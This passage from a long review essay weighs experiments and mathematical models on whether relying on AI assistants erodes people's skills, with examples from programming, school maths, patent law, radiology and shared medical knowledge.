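The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. Participants without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how. Engineers also need this skill to check code that an AI has written. More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, and those without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so people can evidently fail to acquire a new skill even in a field they know well.

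Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six styles.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 |
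| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the last three about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. This difference doesn't show that asking for explanations protects learning, because participants chose how to use the AI, and the better or more curious programmers may have been the ones who asked about concepts. Those who had the AI fix their code were the slowest and scored the lowest, as one would expect if they were struggling anyway.

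*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by assigning the kind of help at random. The trial took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). Over four 90-minute maths sessions, some pupils practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI.

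During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot got grades 48% higher than pupils without AI, and pupils with the hint-giving tutor got grades 127% higher. Everyone then took an exam without AI, and the plain chatbot's users got grades 17% lower than pupils who had practised without AI. These are relative differences, so if pupils who had practised without AI had averaged 60 marks on the exam, the chatbot's users would have averaged about 50.

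The tutor's users scored about the same on the exam as pupils who had practised alone, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Hints therefore seem to have prevented most of the harm, though Fan cautions that failing to detect a loss doesn't prove there was none. But they also produced no measurable gain on the exam, even though the tutor's users had more than doubled their practice grades. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have concluded that both chatbots worked very well.

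Liu and colleagues found that people gave up sooner after using AI. Their trials tested adults on tasks they could mostly do already, whereas pupils learning new maths may do badly because they never understood it. Participants solved fraction problems or answered questions about reading passages, and half had an AI assistant preloaded with the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

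| Test without AI | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues' first experiment was flawed because it excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying the AI's answers. When the researchers repeated the experiment and screened everyone beforehand, the gap in solving shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. The 6-point gap is the better estimate of the effect on fractions.

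Skipped questions account for only about half of the 13-point gap in the reading test. On the questions they attempted, people who had used AI got roughly 83% right, compared with 90% for the others. The participants also had little reason to persist because their pay didn't depend on right answers, whereas a resident who has to pass her exams has more at stake.

In the repeated experiment, people who said they had used the AI mainly for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. But people who had access to the AI and said they didn't use it averaged 89%, well above the 77% average for people without access. Both groups had practised without help, so they should have scored about the same if only the way people practised mattered. The people who declined help were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with,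 although this didn't show up in the three easy screening problems.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker effect. In the experiment, 124 adults put six objects in order using five clues, first alone, then for 20 minutes with or without a simulated AI, and then alone again. The AI revealed the position of one object for a small deduction in points. Between the first and last phases, people without AI improved by 1.95 correct objects per minute. Those with AI improved by 1.66 when the deduction was larger and by 1.32 when it was smaller.

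The difference between cheap help and no help was significant only under a lenient statistical test and may be due to chance. All three groups were about equally accurate at the end, but the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people without AI. The result may be weak partly because 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did.

People who spent a larger share of their time working before they asked for help improved slightly more, but how often they asked didn't predict improvement. An extra minute of unaided work, out of 20 minutes, went with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% less time per puzzle at the end. People chose how long to persist, so this too may partly reflect differences between them.

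### Learners who gained

In another experiment, students who were allowed to use AI learned more. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Half were allowed to use AI, and about 70% of those did, with a proctor present. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points above the others' average of 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and graders rated the essays they wrote without AI higher than the other group's.

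Students with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. Most used the chatbot to explain concepts. Those who mainly had it write for them submitted better essays in the first session, but their advantage was gone a week later. Probably fewer than ten students used it this way, so the experiment is much better evidence about learning from AI explanations than about having AI do the writing.

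Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a trial in which four of the school's professors assigned about 100 upper-level students to do most of a series of legal tasks either with or without AI. AI improved the students' syntheses of source materials by 50% to 70%. All the students then wrote a legal analysis without AI, and those who had used it earlier still did better.

The professors suggest that AI gave these students a stronger foundation for the later work. That is plausible, but the analysis was a later step in the same sequence of tasks, so the students may have done better because they understood these sources, without having become better legal reasoners. Having them analyze a different problem without AI would show whether the skill carried over. When everyone revised with AI in the last phase, some of the strongest memos got worse.

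There is also evidence from ordinary work, in a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of customer-service agents whose AI assistant sometimes went down. According to Yao, agents who had been using the assistant still handled chats faster during these outages than they had before they got it. They may have learned better ways of answering from the AI's suggestions, but some of the speed may have come from more time on the job. Faster chats also aren't necessarily better ones.

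Chess players have had superhuman machines for much longer than any profession. Yao cites a study by Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. Most of the gains went to lower-rated players, and players at world-champion level didn't improve. A chess computer replaces the opponent, so the player still has to find her own moves. She also knows she will have to play without a computer, because contests ban them.

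Radiology has no equally clear case. *Tool and Trainer?* found a gain from practising with AI, but only in a single experiment, which is very different from a residency.

### What separates the results

Much depends on whether the AI does the part of the task that the learner is supposed to practise. The plain chatbot in the Turkish school solved the problems, while the chess computer only supplies an opponent. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues (2026) in which 968 people practised empathic communication, a skill doctors need when they give bad news. The learners did all the talking while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by nearly a standard deviation, which would take an average person past more than 80% of the group.

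People can learn from help that includes the answer. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a maths experiment with 274 people, in which those who saw worked solutions written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. A worked solution also shows the steps, so someone who is completely stuck may learn more from reading it than from continuing alone. The Turkish comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving hints instead of answers. As Contractor and Reyes note, teachers had designed the tutor's hints, so its users may have benefited from better content as well as from having to finish the problems themselves.

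Learners who copy answers from AI can miss feedback on their own mistakes. Liu and colleagues showed participants the correct solution after each wrong answer, so people who copied right answers from the AI rarely saw their own mistakes corrected. In Wu and colleagues' study, participants learned how many objects they had placed correctly and could try again, which may be one reason nearly everyone improved.

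The learner's aim may also matter. Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat fee and told them to finish quickly. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them according to how well they did. Neither team tested whether this made a difference, but a junior lawyer whose work is due in an hour is in much the same position as Shen and Tamkin's programmers, even if her firm considers the work training.

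Prior skill may determine whether someone can learn from an AI's work. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of this in a profession, a three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms. Independent lawyers scored the drafts without knowing who had used AI. Drafts written with AI scored 0.34 standard deviations higher after ten days and 0.38 higher after ninety, and lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained the most.

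After three months, the lawyers reviewed and corrected patents without AI. Senior lawyers who had been using it outscored those who had not by 0.45 standard deviations, enough to move an average lawyer to about the top third. Junior lawyers, who had gained most with the AI, showed no average gain without it. According to Yao, more of them did well and more did poorly than in the control group. Autor and colleagues interpret this as AI speeding up learning for some juniors and replacing it for others. A beginner may notice that the AI's version of a claim differs from hers without seeing why it is better, which an experienced lawyer can see and remember.

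The evidence for this explanation is thin. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary of the trial, reports only 24 juniors in the unaided test, seven of them in the control group. With groups that small, a difference would have to be about 0.9 standard deviations, twice the gain that the seniors showed, to stand out clearly from chance. The juniors could therefore have gained as much as the seniors without the test detecting it. The wider spread of scores is also weak evidence because the control group was so small.

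Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the full trial (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*), and those who dropped out may have been the busiest or the least impressed. Google employs six of the seven researchers and paid for the trial. AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* gives Google's "user acquisition goals" as one reason for making the AI group twice as large as the other. None of this makes the result wrong, but a second trial with far more juniors would be very useful.

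Beginners have gained from AI in other settings. Contractor and Reyes's students gained although they knew little about their subjects, and chess computers helped weaker players most. Perhaps beginners can learn facts from an AI's explanation more easily than they can learn the judgment that a patent lawyer needs.

The delay before testing doesn't fully explain why some studies find a loss and others a gain. In tests given after a few minutes, Shen and Tamkin found a loss, while Contractor and Reyes found a gain that shrank by nearly half in a week. Fan cites an experiment by Barcaui (2025) in which 120 students took a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the usual way. An immediate test can understate what people learned, because someone who has just lost a helpful tool may be too annoyed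 to try. It can also overstate how much they will retain, because someone who has just read a clear explanation may have forgotten it by the next month.

Autor also warns young professionals about an "illusion of competence", the danger that they won't notice what they are missing (Lichtenberg 2026, *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*). The experimental support for this worry is mixed. Shen and Tamkin's AI users correctly rated their own learning lower than the other group rated theirs, and Contractor and Reyes's students with AI estimated its effect on their scores fairly accurately. But Wu and colleagues found that people's speed with AI overstated how well they would do without it. A supervisor who sees only the assisted work is therefore more likely than the learner to overestimate the learner's skill.

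### From an hour's practice to years of training

Most of these experiments lasted about an hour or less, but a residency lasts years. Suppose a resident with AI learns a fifth less from each scan. If she reads scans at the same rate as a resident without AI, she would learn as much in five years as the other resident learns in four. If the AI also let her read 25% more scans in the same time, both would learn the same amount (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). An experiment that fixes the number of problems can detect whether people learn less from each one, but not whether they would use the time saved to do more of them.

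The loss might also shrink or grow over the years. People usually improve fastest at the beginning, so a resident who is a year behind may be only slightly worse by the end of training. But later skills often depend on earlier ones, as Liu and colleagues argue about fractions and algebra. A resident who never learned what normal dense tissue looks like will have trouble learning to spot the faint distortions that cancer causes in it. An hour-long experiment can't show which effect is stronger.

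People also learn how to use a tool, so the programmers who pasted in code might or might not have changed their habits after failing the quiz. They would have had more reason to if their jobs depended on it. In an early pilot, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. Their main experiment also used a chat window, where people at least had to work out what to ask. They expect a bigger loss from assistants that complete code automatically or do whole tasks.

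Records from online learning cover longer periods. Fan describes a study by Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problem it could solve. Their results got worse on later supervised tests and better on unsupervised ones. We would expect this if students were using AI for both practice and unsupervised tests, but the students may also have changed in other ways over the same years.

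Yao followed 10,419 people who practised competitive programming on the website Codeforces between 2018 and 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, ordinary users whose signs were one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, a shortfall of about 6% of the average gain. Yao found no clear difference among users who had got into two elite contests that ban AI. In one of those contests, teams whose members had shifted further towards AI-style practice scored somewhat higher, if they had started in the AI era.

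The signs are ambiguous, because programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt as they improve. That could explain the elite teams' scores even if AI hadn't helped them at all, although the link was weaker among people who had started before AI. Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, keep out people who let it do their practice for them. If so, the teams' results show that people can practise with AI and still become excellent, but not how many others would have qualified if they had practised differently.

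## How reliance and skill affect each other over time

Most experiments on skill test how using AI changes what people can do without it. But skill also affects how much people use AI. A radiologist who gets worse at reading scans has more reason to let the AI read them, which gives her less practice and makes her worse still. The experiments have been too short to show whether this happens over a career. Several researchers have instead used mathematical models to work out where it would lead, under simple assumptions about how people learn, forget and delegate.

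### Learning, forgetting and delegating

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a learner who repeatedly faces the same kind of task. She does some of the tasks herself and delegates the rest to an AI. Her skill, S, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance. D is the share of tasks she delegates, and A is the AI's skill. Work done with skill S has a loss of (1 − S)², which measures how far it falls short of perfect and is not an error rate.

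With the values they use as their default, her skill changes like this:

rate of change of S = S(1 − S) × [(1 − D)(1 − S) − 2DS]

The first term in the square brackets represents learning. She learns only from the tasks she does herself, and learns faster when she has more left to learn. The second term represents forgetting, which grows with the share of tasks she delegates and with how much skill she has. The 2 sets the strength of the forgetting. The factor S(1 − S) keeps skill between 0 and 1.

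Her delegation changes like this:

rate of change of D = 3D(1 − D) × [(1 − S)² − (1 − A)²]

The brackets compare her loss with the AI's. She delegates more when hers is larger and less when it is smaller, and the 3 sets how quickly she adjusts. She therefore increases her reliance only when the AI is doing better than she is, as a sensible person would if she cared only about today's work. She overlooks only how delegating will affect her skill later.

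### A resident who starts slightly behind the AI

Suppose a resident starts with a skill of 0.4, the AI has a skill of 0.5, and she delegates 30% of her scans to it. Her average loss is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.327, compared with 0.36 if she read every scan herself. The AI helps her from the first day, so she starts to delegate more.

Her skill also rises at first, because she still does most of the reading. In a numerical solution of the equations, her skill peaks at about 0.43, when she is delegating about 40% of her scans. After that, she forgets faster than she learns. The AI's lead widens, so she delegates more and forgets faster still. She ends up delegating everything, with a skill of 0 and a loss of 0.25, which is the AI's loss.

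If she had read every scan herself, she would have overtaken the AI and her loss would have approached 0. Her loss would have fallen below the AI user's when her skill reached about 0.44, before she caught up with the AI. This is because the AI user has learned less and still reads about two-thirds of the scans herself.

The AI user is unlikely to notice any of this. Her loss starts at 0.327, falls to just under 0.30, rises to about 0.31 and then settles at 0.25, so her results are always better than when she started. To see what she has given up, she would have to compare herself with a colleague who had practised alone.

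A small difference in initial delegation can reverse the outcome. If the resident had started by delegating 20% of her scans instead of 30%, her initial loss would have been slightly higher, at 0.338, but she would have learned fast enough to overtake the AI. She would then have delegated less and less until her loss approached 0.

The tipping point is at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation of one third. There she is as good as the AI, so she has no reason to change how much she delegates, and her learning (2/3 × 0.5) offsets her forgetting (2 × 1/3 × 0.5). The balance is unstable. If she delegates slightly more, her skill slips, the AI looks better, and she delegates more again. A boundary through this point separates the starting positions that lead to high skill from those that lead to low skill. By Huang and Vishnoi's approximation, the boundary for someone with a skill of 0.4 is at about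 24% delegation, which is why starting at 20% leads to high skill and starting at 30% leads to low skill.

Forgetting can lead to two different outcomes only because the resident adjusts how much she delegates based on her results. If she kept her delegation fixed at 30%, her skill would settle at about 0.54 wherever it started. Adjusting faster makes low skill more likely for someone less skilled than the AI and less likely for someone more skilled.

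### What a better AI changes

Huang and Vishnoi prove that a better AI enlarges the set of starting positions that lead to low skill. The resident keeps delegating more until she is as good as the AI. If the AI is better, she has to improve more to reach that point, so her practice shrinks for longer. The table shows where the tipping point lies for three levels of AI skill when the decay strength is 2.

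| AI's skill | Share delegated at the tipping point | Final loss in the low-skill outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.01 |

The resident who delegated 20% was safe with the first AI but wouldn't be with the second. As the AI approaches perfection, the boundary falls to zero, so almost any amount of delegation eventually leads to low skill.

The last column matters as much as the middle one, though. A better AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely but also less harmful, because a person who delegates everything has the same loss as the AI. With an AI at 0.9, she gives up only 0.01 by never learning to read scans.

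Huang and Vishnoi also relaxed some of their assumptions. If the resident overestimates the AI, low skill becomes more likely. If she learns something from studying its output, her skill no longer ends up at 0. When this learning is as strong as the forgetting, her skill settles at half the AI's. However strong the learning is, her skill can't rise above the AI's, because she learns only from the AI. This limit may be too pessimistic for people like the senior patent lawyers, who did better on unaided work after three months of using AI.

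### If practice never beats the AI

The model's warning depends on the assumption that a person can overtake the AI with enough practice. Huang and Vishnoi build this into their scale by having practice lead to a skill of 1 and setting the AI's skill below 1. This assumption is already false for some tasks. In the kidney-disease trial, GPT-5 was right about twice as often as doctors working alone, most of whom were specialists.

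Suppose that a radiologist's skill can't rise above 0.8 however much she practises, and the AI's skill is 0.9. She is never better than the AI, so she keeps delegating more and there is no tipping point. Her loss is 0.01 if she delegates everything and at best 0.04 if she practises for the rest of her career. On accuracy alone, the low-skill outcome is now better, and a hospital that forced her to keep practising would make its patients' results worse.

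Three costs remain, and Huang and Vishnoi's main model leaves all of them out.

Radiologists have to rely on their own skill when the AI is unavailable. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of scans, a practised radiologist on 85%, and one who has lost her skill on 60%. To keep a radiologist in practice, the hospital has her read a fifth of her scans without the AI. While the AI is working, this causes 20 extra mistakes per 1,000 scans (0.2 × 0.10 × 1,000). When the AI is down, her skill prevents 250 mistakes per 1,000. The practice therefore prevents more mistakes than it causes only if the AI is down more than about 7% of the time, which would be a very unreliable system. Practice is easier to justify if she can get it without withholding the AI's reading from patients, for example by reading old scans. An average may also be the wrong way to judge an outage, because the mistakes all come at once.

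People may also use the AI on cases unlike those they tested it on, such as images from a new scanner. This failure can be harder to notice than an outage, because the system may keep producing verdicts as usual while misreading the images. Huang and Vishnoi consider an AI that is good at some tasks and bad at others, but they represent its ability with a single average, so the person in their model can't learn to delegate only where the AI is strong.

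Finally, a person who is worse than the AI on average may still catch some of its mistakes. The radiologist who overruled a 90%-accurate AI only on her easy scans gained 25 correct answers per 1,000. If her accuracy on those scans fell from 95% to below 90%, that gain would disappear. Huang and Vishnoi's model doesn't include this kind of checking, because each task goes entirely to the person or entirely to the AI.

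### A firm that needs a human fallback

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) covers the case that Huang and Vishnoi exclude. In its model, the AI already does the task better than the worker, but sometimes it fails and she has to do the task alone. A firm decides how much to involve her in the work over two periods. Involving her lowers output now but leaves her more skilled later.

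One paper distinguishes the AI's capability, which is how good its work is when it functions, from its reliability, which is how often it functions. For a firm whose workers can't leave, future improvements in capability don't affect how much skill it wants to preserve, because skill earns the firm something only when the AI is down. Improvements in reliability lead the firm to invest less in skill, because it needs that skill as a fallback less often.

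More reliable AI also makes it harder for workers to maintain the skills they need when it fails. In the model, workers learn both from working with a functioning AI and from coping without it. With the learning and forgetting rates from one of the paper's illustrations, a worker keeps her skill if 63% of the work goes through her and the AI fails 35% of the time. If the AI fails 1% of the time, 98% of the work has to go through her. These figures depend heavily on how people learn. If workers learned as well from every task done alongside a functioning AI as from coping without it, 38% would be enough at any level of reliability.

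The firm spends most of this effort on its least skilled workers, since they have the most to gain and their wages rise least as they improve. The pattern can reverse when workers are free to leave. Skilled workers then choose the employer who will make them more skilled, so firms may compete for them by giving them more to do. But workers also take their skills with them when they leave. In one of the paper's examples, of two identical firms, one ends up training its workers fully and the other not at all. The second earns more per worker (7.73 against 7.47) because it can hire people the first has trained.

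A decision about how much AI to use can be sensible for the firm and bad for the worker. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes a related model by Caosun and Aral, in which workers can end up worse off over their lives than if AI had never arrived. This happens when whoever makes the decision plans less far ahead than the worker, or when the firm ignores the skill's value to the worker. For example, a manager who will change jobs in two years has little reason to consider how well a resident will read scans 20 years from now.

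Singh and colleagues probably understate the value of skill. In their model, involving a worker who is less skilled than the AI always lowers output while the AI is running, so she can never improve its work by spotting a mistake. Every failure in the model is also visible, so the firm always knows when to call on her. A firm whose AI makes mistakes that look plausible would have more reason to keep skilled people than it would in the model.

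### Requiring a fifth of tasks without AI

If people get too little practice when they are free to delegate, an employer or regulator could require them to practise. Park, Kim and Han (2026) simulate such a rule in *The enrichment paradox*. Their equations resemble Huang and Vishnoi's, with two main differences: people who have lost all their skill can still relearn it, though very slowly at first, and people delegate more when others around them do. The title comes from ecology, where enriching a prey species' food supply can destabilise both the prey and its predators.

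In Park and colleagues' simulations, people keep an average skill above 0.80 as long as the AI's capability is below about 0.80 of an expert's. Average skill falls to 0.59 when the AI is at 0.85 and to 0.16 when it is at 0.90. This threshold comes from chance events in the simulation. When the equations leave out chance, a population of fully skilled people stays skilled for any AI short of expert level. Park and colleagues cap the AI's capability at 1, so they don't consider AIs that are better than experts.

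They then required people to do a share of tasks without an AI whose capability was 0.90.

| Tasks done without AI by rule | Average skill |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

Doing a fifth of tasks without AI left people with 92% more skill than having no rule, but their skill was still only 0.305, less than a third of the maximum and below the 0.5 that Park and colleagues treat as resilient. This contradicts their claim that the rule would preserve "the majority of human capability". If people delegated the other four-fifths of tasks to the AI, average performance would be about 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.305 = 0.78, compared with 0.90 if they delegated everything. Whether the extra skill justifies this drop in performance depends on how often the AI fails and what happens when it does.

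AI outages have a similar effect to the rule, since people have to do the work themselves until the system is back. In the simulation, average skill fell to 0.127 when the AI never failed, but was 0.346 when it was unavailable a quarter of the time. Park and colleagues call this "antifragility", a term for systems that benefit from disorder. The outages do leave the simulated people more skilled, but the figure leaves out the harm to anyone who needed the AI while it was down, so a hospital would do better to schedule practice without the AI than to buy a less reliable system.

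The paper's equations don't support its strongest claim, that lost skill is practically irreversible and that a society which had delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. If people with almost no skill stopped delegating completely, they would improve slowly at first and then faster, because skill helps people learn. They would get halfway to full skill in about 4.6 times the model's basic learning time. In the paper's sensitivity test, recovery takes between 28 and 78 of the model's time units, depending on how much ability people retain. Recovery is hard in this model because people don't want to stop delegating while the AI is so much better than they are.

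### Whether a population can go back

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, asks when people would stop using AI. He models a population in which each person works either with or without AI, occasionally compares results with someone else, and may copy that person's choice. The value of work without AI equals the person's skill, which has a maximum of 1. Work with AI has the same value for everyone, regardless of skill.

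In the simplest version, a population of experts takes up AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than expert work, which has a value of 1. Switching back is harder because someone who gives up AI after years of using it starts with almost no skill. For a while nobody wants to copy her, and she is tempted to return to AI herself. The population goes back to working without AI only if people like her regain enough skill before they start using it again.

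With Lambiotte's default values, this happens if AI-assisted work is worth less than about 0.32. Between 0.32 and 1, experts stay experts and dependent people stay dependent, even though they would produce better work if they all relearned the skill. If people relearned twice as fast, the lower limit would rise to 0.49, and a population whose AI-assisted work was worth 0.4 could stop being dependent.

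The speed at which people forget doesn't affect either limit, but it affects how easily a mixed population tips into dependence. When AI-assisted work is worth 0.6, the tipping point is at 71% of people using AI if they forget slowly, and at 48% if they forget four times as fast. Training could aim to slow forgetting, which makes dependence less likely, or to speed up relearning, which helps people recover from it. If Greengrass is right that people relearn a skill faster than they first learn it, deskilled radiologists could regain their skills more easily than a generation that never learned them could acquire them.

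A temporary advantage can cause lasting dependence. Lambiotte raised the value of AI-assisted work from 0.6 to 1.2, as might happen during a period of low prices, then returned it to 0.6. The population always went back to working without AI when the advantage lasted 15 time units, but never did when it lasted 17, which is roughly four months if people reconsider their use of AI about once a week. This version includes a little random experimenting with AI, because otherwise nobody in a population of experts would try it.

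The effect of skill also depends on who has it. Lambiotte compared populations in which 70% of people used AI and the average skill was 0.6. Populations returned to working without AI if the skill belonged mostly to people who already worked that way, and became fully dependent if it belonged mostly to AI users. A person's skill had about three times as much influence if she worked without AI, because others could see how good her work was and because she was maintaining her skill. An employer that tracked only average skill and the share of staff using AI could fail to notice that its workforce was about to become fully dependent.

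Lambiotte builds on a model by Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, which includes a force that works against dependence. As more people use the same AI, their work becomes more alike and so less valuable, which gives some of them a reason to return to working alone. Dependence sustains itself only if the loss of skill has a stronger effect than this loss of originality. Otherwise, AI users and independent workers coexist. That may well happen among novelists or designers, but it seems less likely in medicine, where a correct diagnosis is just as valuable if another doctor would have made the same one.

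Frigerio and colleagues also find that when people rarely switch between the two ways of working, the population is less likely to get stuck in dependence but more likely to divide into experts and people who can't manage without AI.

### Why these models can't forecast

These models are useful for checking whether an argument is consistent. They show that people can lose a valuable skill through a series of reasonable choices, without anyone being lazy or deceived. But the researchers build the loss of skill into their equations, so the results are not evidence that it happens. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) acknowledges that AI assistance in its model can fully substitute for effort, and so "mechanically leads to effort reduction and thus skill degradation".

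None of the four main models has been calibrated well enough to predict what will happen in a real profession. Lambiotte doesn't fit his model to any data. Singh and colleagues explain how firms could measure the quantities in theirs, but don't estimate them. Huang and Vishnoi demonstrate their method on synthetic data and describe their model as a guide to what kinds of outcome are possible.

Park and colleagues go furthest, but their evidence is thin. They estimate how fast people forget in four fields from a single observation in each, so the estimated rate is bound to fit. One observation is the drop in adenoma detection among the Polish endoscopists, which may have resulted more from chance and a change in patients than from forgetting. Another is the exam gap between the Turkish pupils who practised with a chatbot and those who practised alone, but the chatbot group may never have learned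 the material in the first place.

Park and colleagues' larger test uses 102 average maths scores from 15 countries in PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, between 2003 and 2022. Internet use stands in for delegation. Their model fits the scores closely. A separate straight line for each country fits even more closely, but they prefer their model because it needs 3 adjustable numbers instead of 30. The scores contain no sudden collapse, so they can't show whether there is a threshold. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and call the threshold a hypothesis.

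There is also some evidence against the assumption in most of these models that people rely on AI more whenever it does better than they do. The kidney specialists and their colleagues kept about half of their wrong answers even after GPT-5 had shown them the right one. People this reluctant to switch would become dependent much more slowly than Huang and Vishnoi's learner, if at all. And where mistakes take years to discover, as in breast screening, people may not know whether they or the AI is doing better.

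Huang and Vishnoi describe how to test their model. Researchers would record how much each person delegates and regularly give everyone randomly chosen tasks to do without AI. The tasks have to be random because people who choose what to do alone may pick the easy ones. If the model is right, the skills of people who start at the same level but delegate different amounts should diverge, and a stronger AI should push more of them towards low skill. If early reliance made no difference to later skill, that would be evidence against the model.

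## How a whole profession or society can lose expertise

A radiologist who can no longer recognise a rare tumour without AI can still send the scan to a colleague who can. Suppose a region has ten radiologists, and each independently has a 50% chance of having kept that skill. The chance that all ten have lost it is about 1 in 1,000. If each radiologist's chance of having kept it drops to 10%, the chance that all ten have lost it rises to about 35%. Many members of a profession can therefore lose a skill with little harm, but further losses can quite quickly leave nobody to ask.

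A profession can also lose expertise without any of its members forgetting anything. Radiologists depend on other doctors' published research and case reports, on training from senior colleagues, and on second opinions from people who make different mistakes. Deference to AI could weaken each of these.

### How AI advice could shrink shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens to a community's shared knowledge when its members take advice from AI. In this model, a doctor has to understand both how a disease works in general and what is going on in her particular patient. Facts about the patient are useless to her unless she also understands the disease.

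When a doctor works hard on a case, she learns about the patient, which helps her directly. She also adds a little to what all doctors know, for example by writing up something unusual. She ignores this second benefit when she decides how hard to work, because almost all of it goes to other people.

When an AI gives a doctor accurate advice about a patient, she gains less from working the case out herself, so she puts in less effort and the profession learns less from her. The profession's shared knowledge goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear, so it shrinks unless people keep adding to it. As it shrinks, facts about a particular patient become less useful, and doctors have even less reason to make an effort.

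Acemoglu and colleagues measure shared knowledge by its precision, X, which is higher when people are less uncertain about the general facts. It changes from one period to the next like this:

1 ÷ (next period's X) = 1 ÷ (X + R) + D

R is the precision that everyone's effort adds, and D is the uncertainty that changes in the world add. Suppose D is 0.5 and R is 1 before AI, which keeps X steady at 1. By the model's formula, doctors are then right about the disease 68% of the time. If they are also right about the patient 68% of the time, they get both right in 47% of cases. Now suppose AI raises their accuracy about the patient to 95%.

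| Doctors' effort | Right about the disease | Right about the patient | Right about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 68% | 68% | 47% |
| Half as much, in the long run | 62% | 95% | 59% |
| None, after 2 periods | 52% | 95% | 49% |
| None, after 3 periods | 47% | 95% | 45% |
| None, after 10 periods | 32% | 95% | 30% |

Doctors who make half the effort still do better than they did before AI. If they contribute nothing, they do worse by the third period, even though the AI's advice about patients is still as good as it was. The effort levels in this example are invented, but in the full model people choose how hard to work.

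Shared knowledge can collapse completely only if people respond so strongly to the rewards of effort that a 10% fall in the benefit of extra effort cuts effort by more than a third (an elasticity above 4). In that case, if the AI's accuracy is below a certain threshold, shared knowledge survives as long as there is enough of it to begin with, much as the resident's skill did in Huang and Vishnoi's model. Above that threshold, it disappears however much there was at the start.

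With an elasticity below 4, there is no such collapse, but more accurate advice still reduces shared knowledge. In both cases, the model's measure of welfare rises with the AI's accuracy up to a point and then falls. Once advice about patients is good, improving it further helps little, while each further loss of shared knowledge does more harm because less of it is left.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has measured the elasticity. They expect it to be low among doctors, lawyers and engineers, who must keep their licences and can be sued. The threshold of 4 also depends on how closely private and public learning are linked. If a doctor who doubled her effort raised her public contribution by only 41%, the threshold would be 8.

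The most questionable assumption is that the AI can supply information about patients but not knowledge of the disease. In the model, this makes its advice useless once doctors no longer understand the subject. But a radiologist can order a biopsy when the AI labels a scan "suspicious", even if she has forgotten how tumours grow, and a chatbot that recommends a treatment has already applied general knowledge for the doctor. Acemoglu and colleagues argue more convincingly that AI systems get their general knowledge from people, so if nobody studies a new disease, the AI won't be able to advise on treating it either.

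### The proposal to limit AI's accuracy

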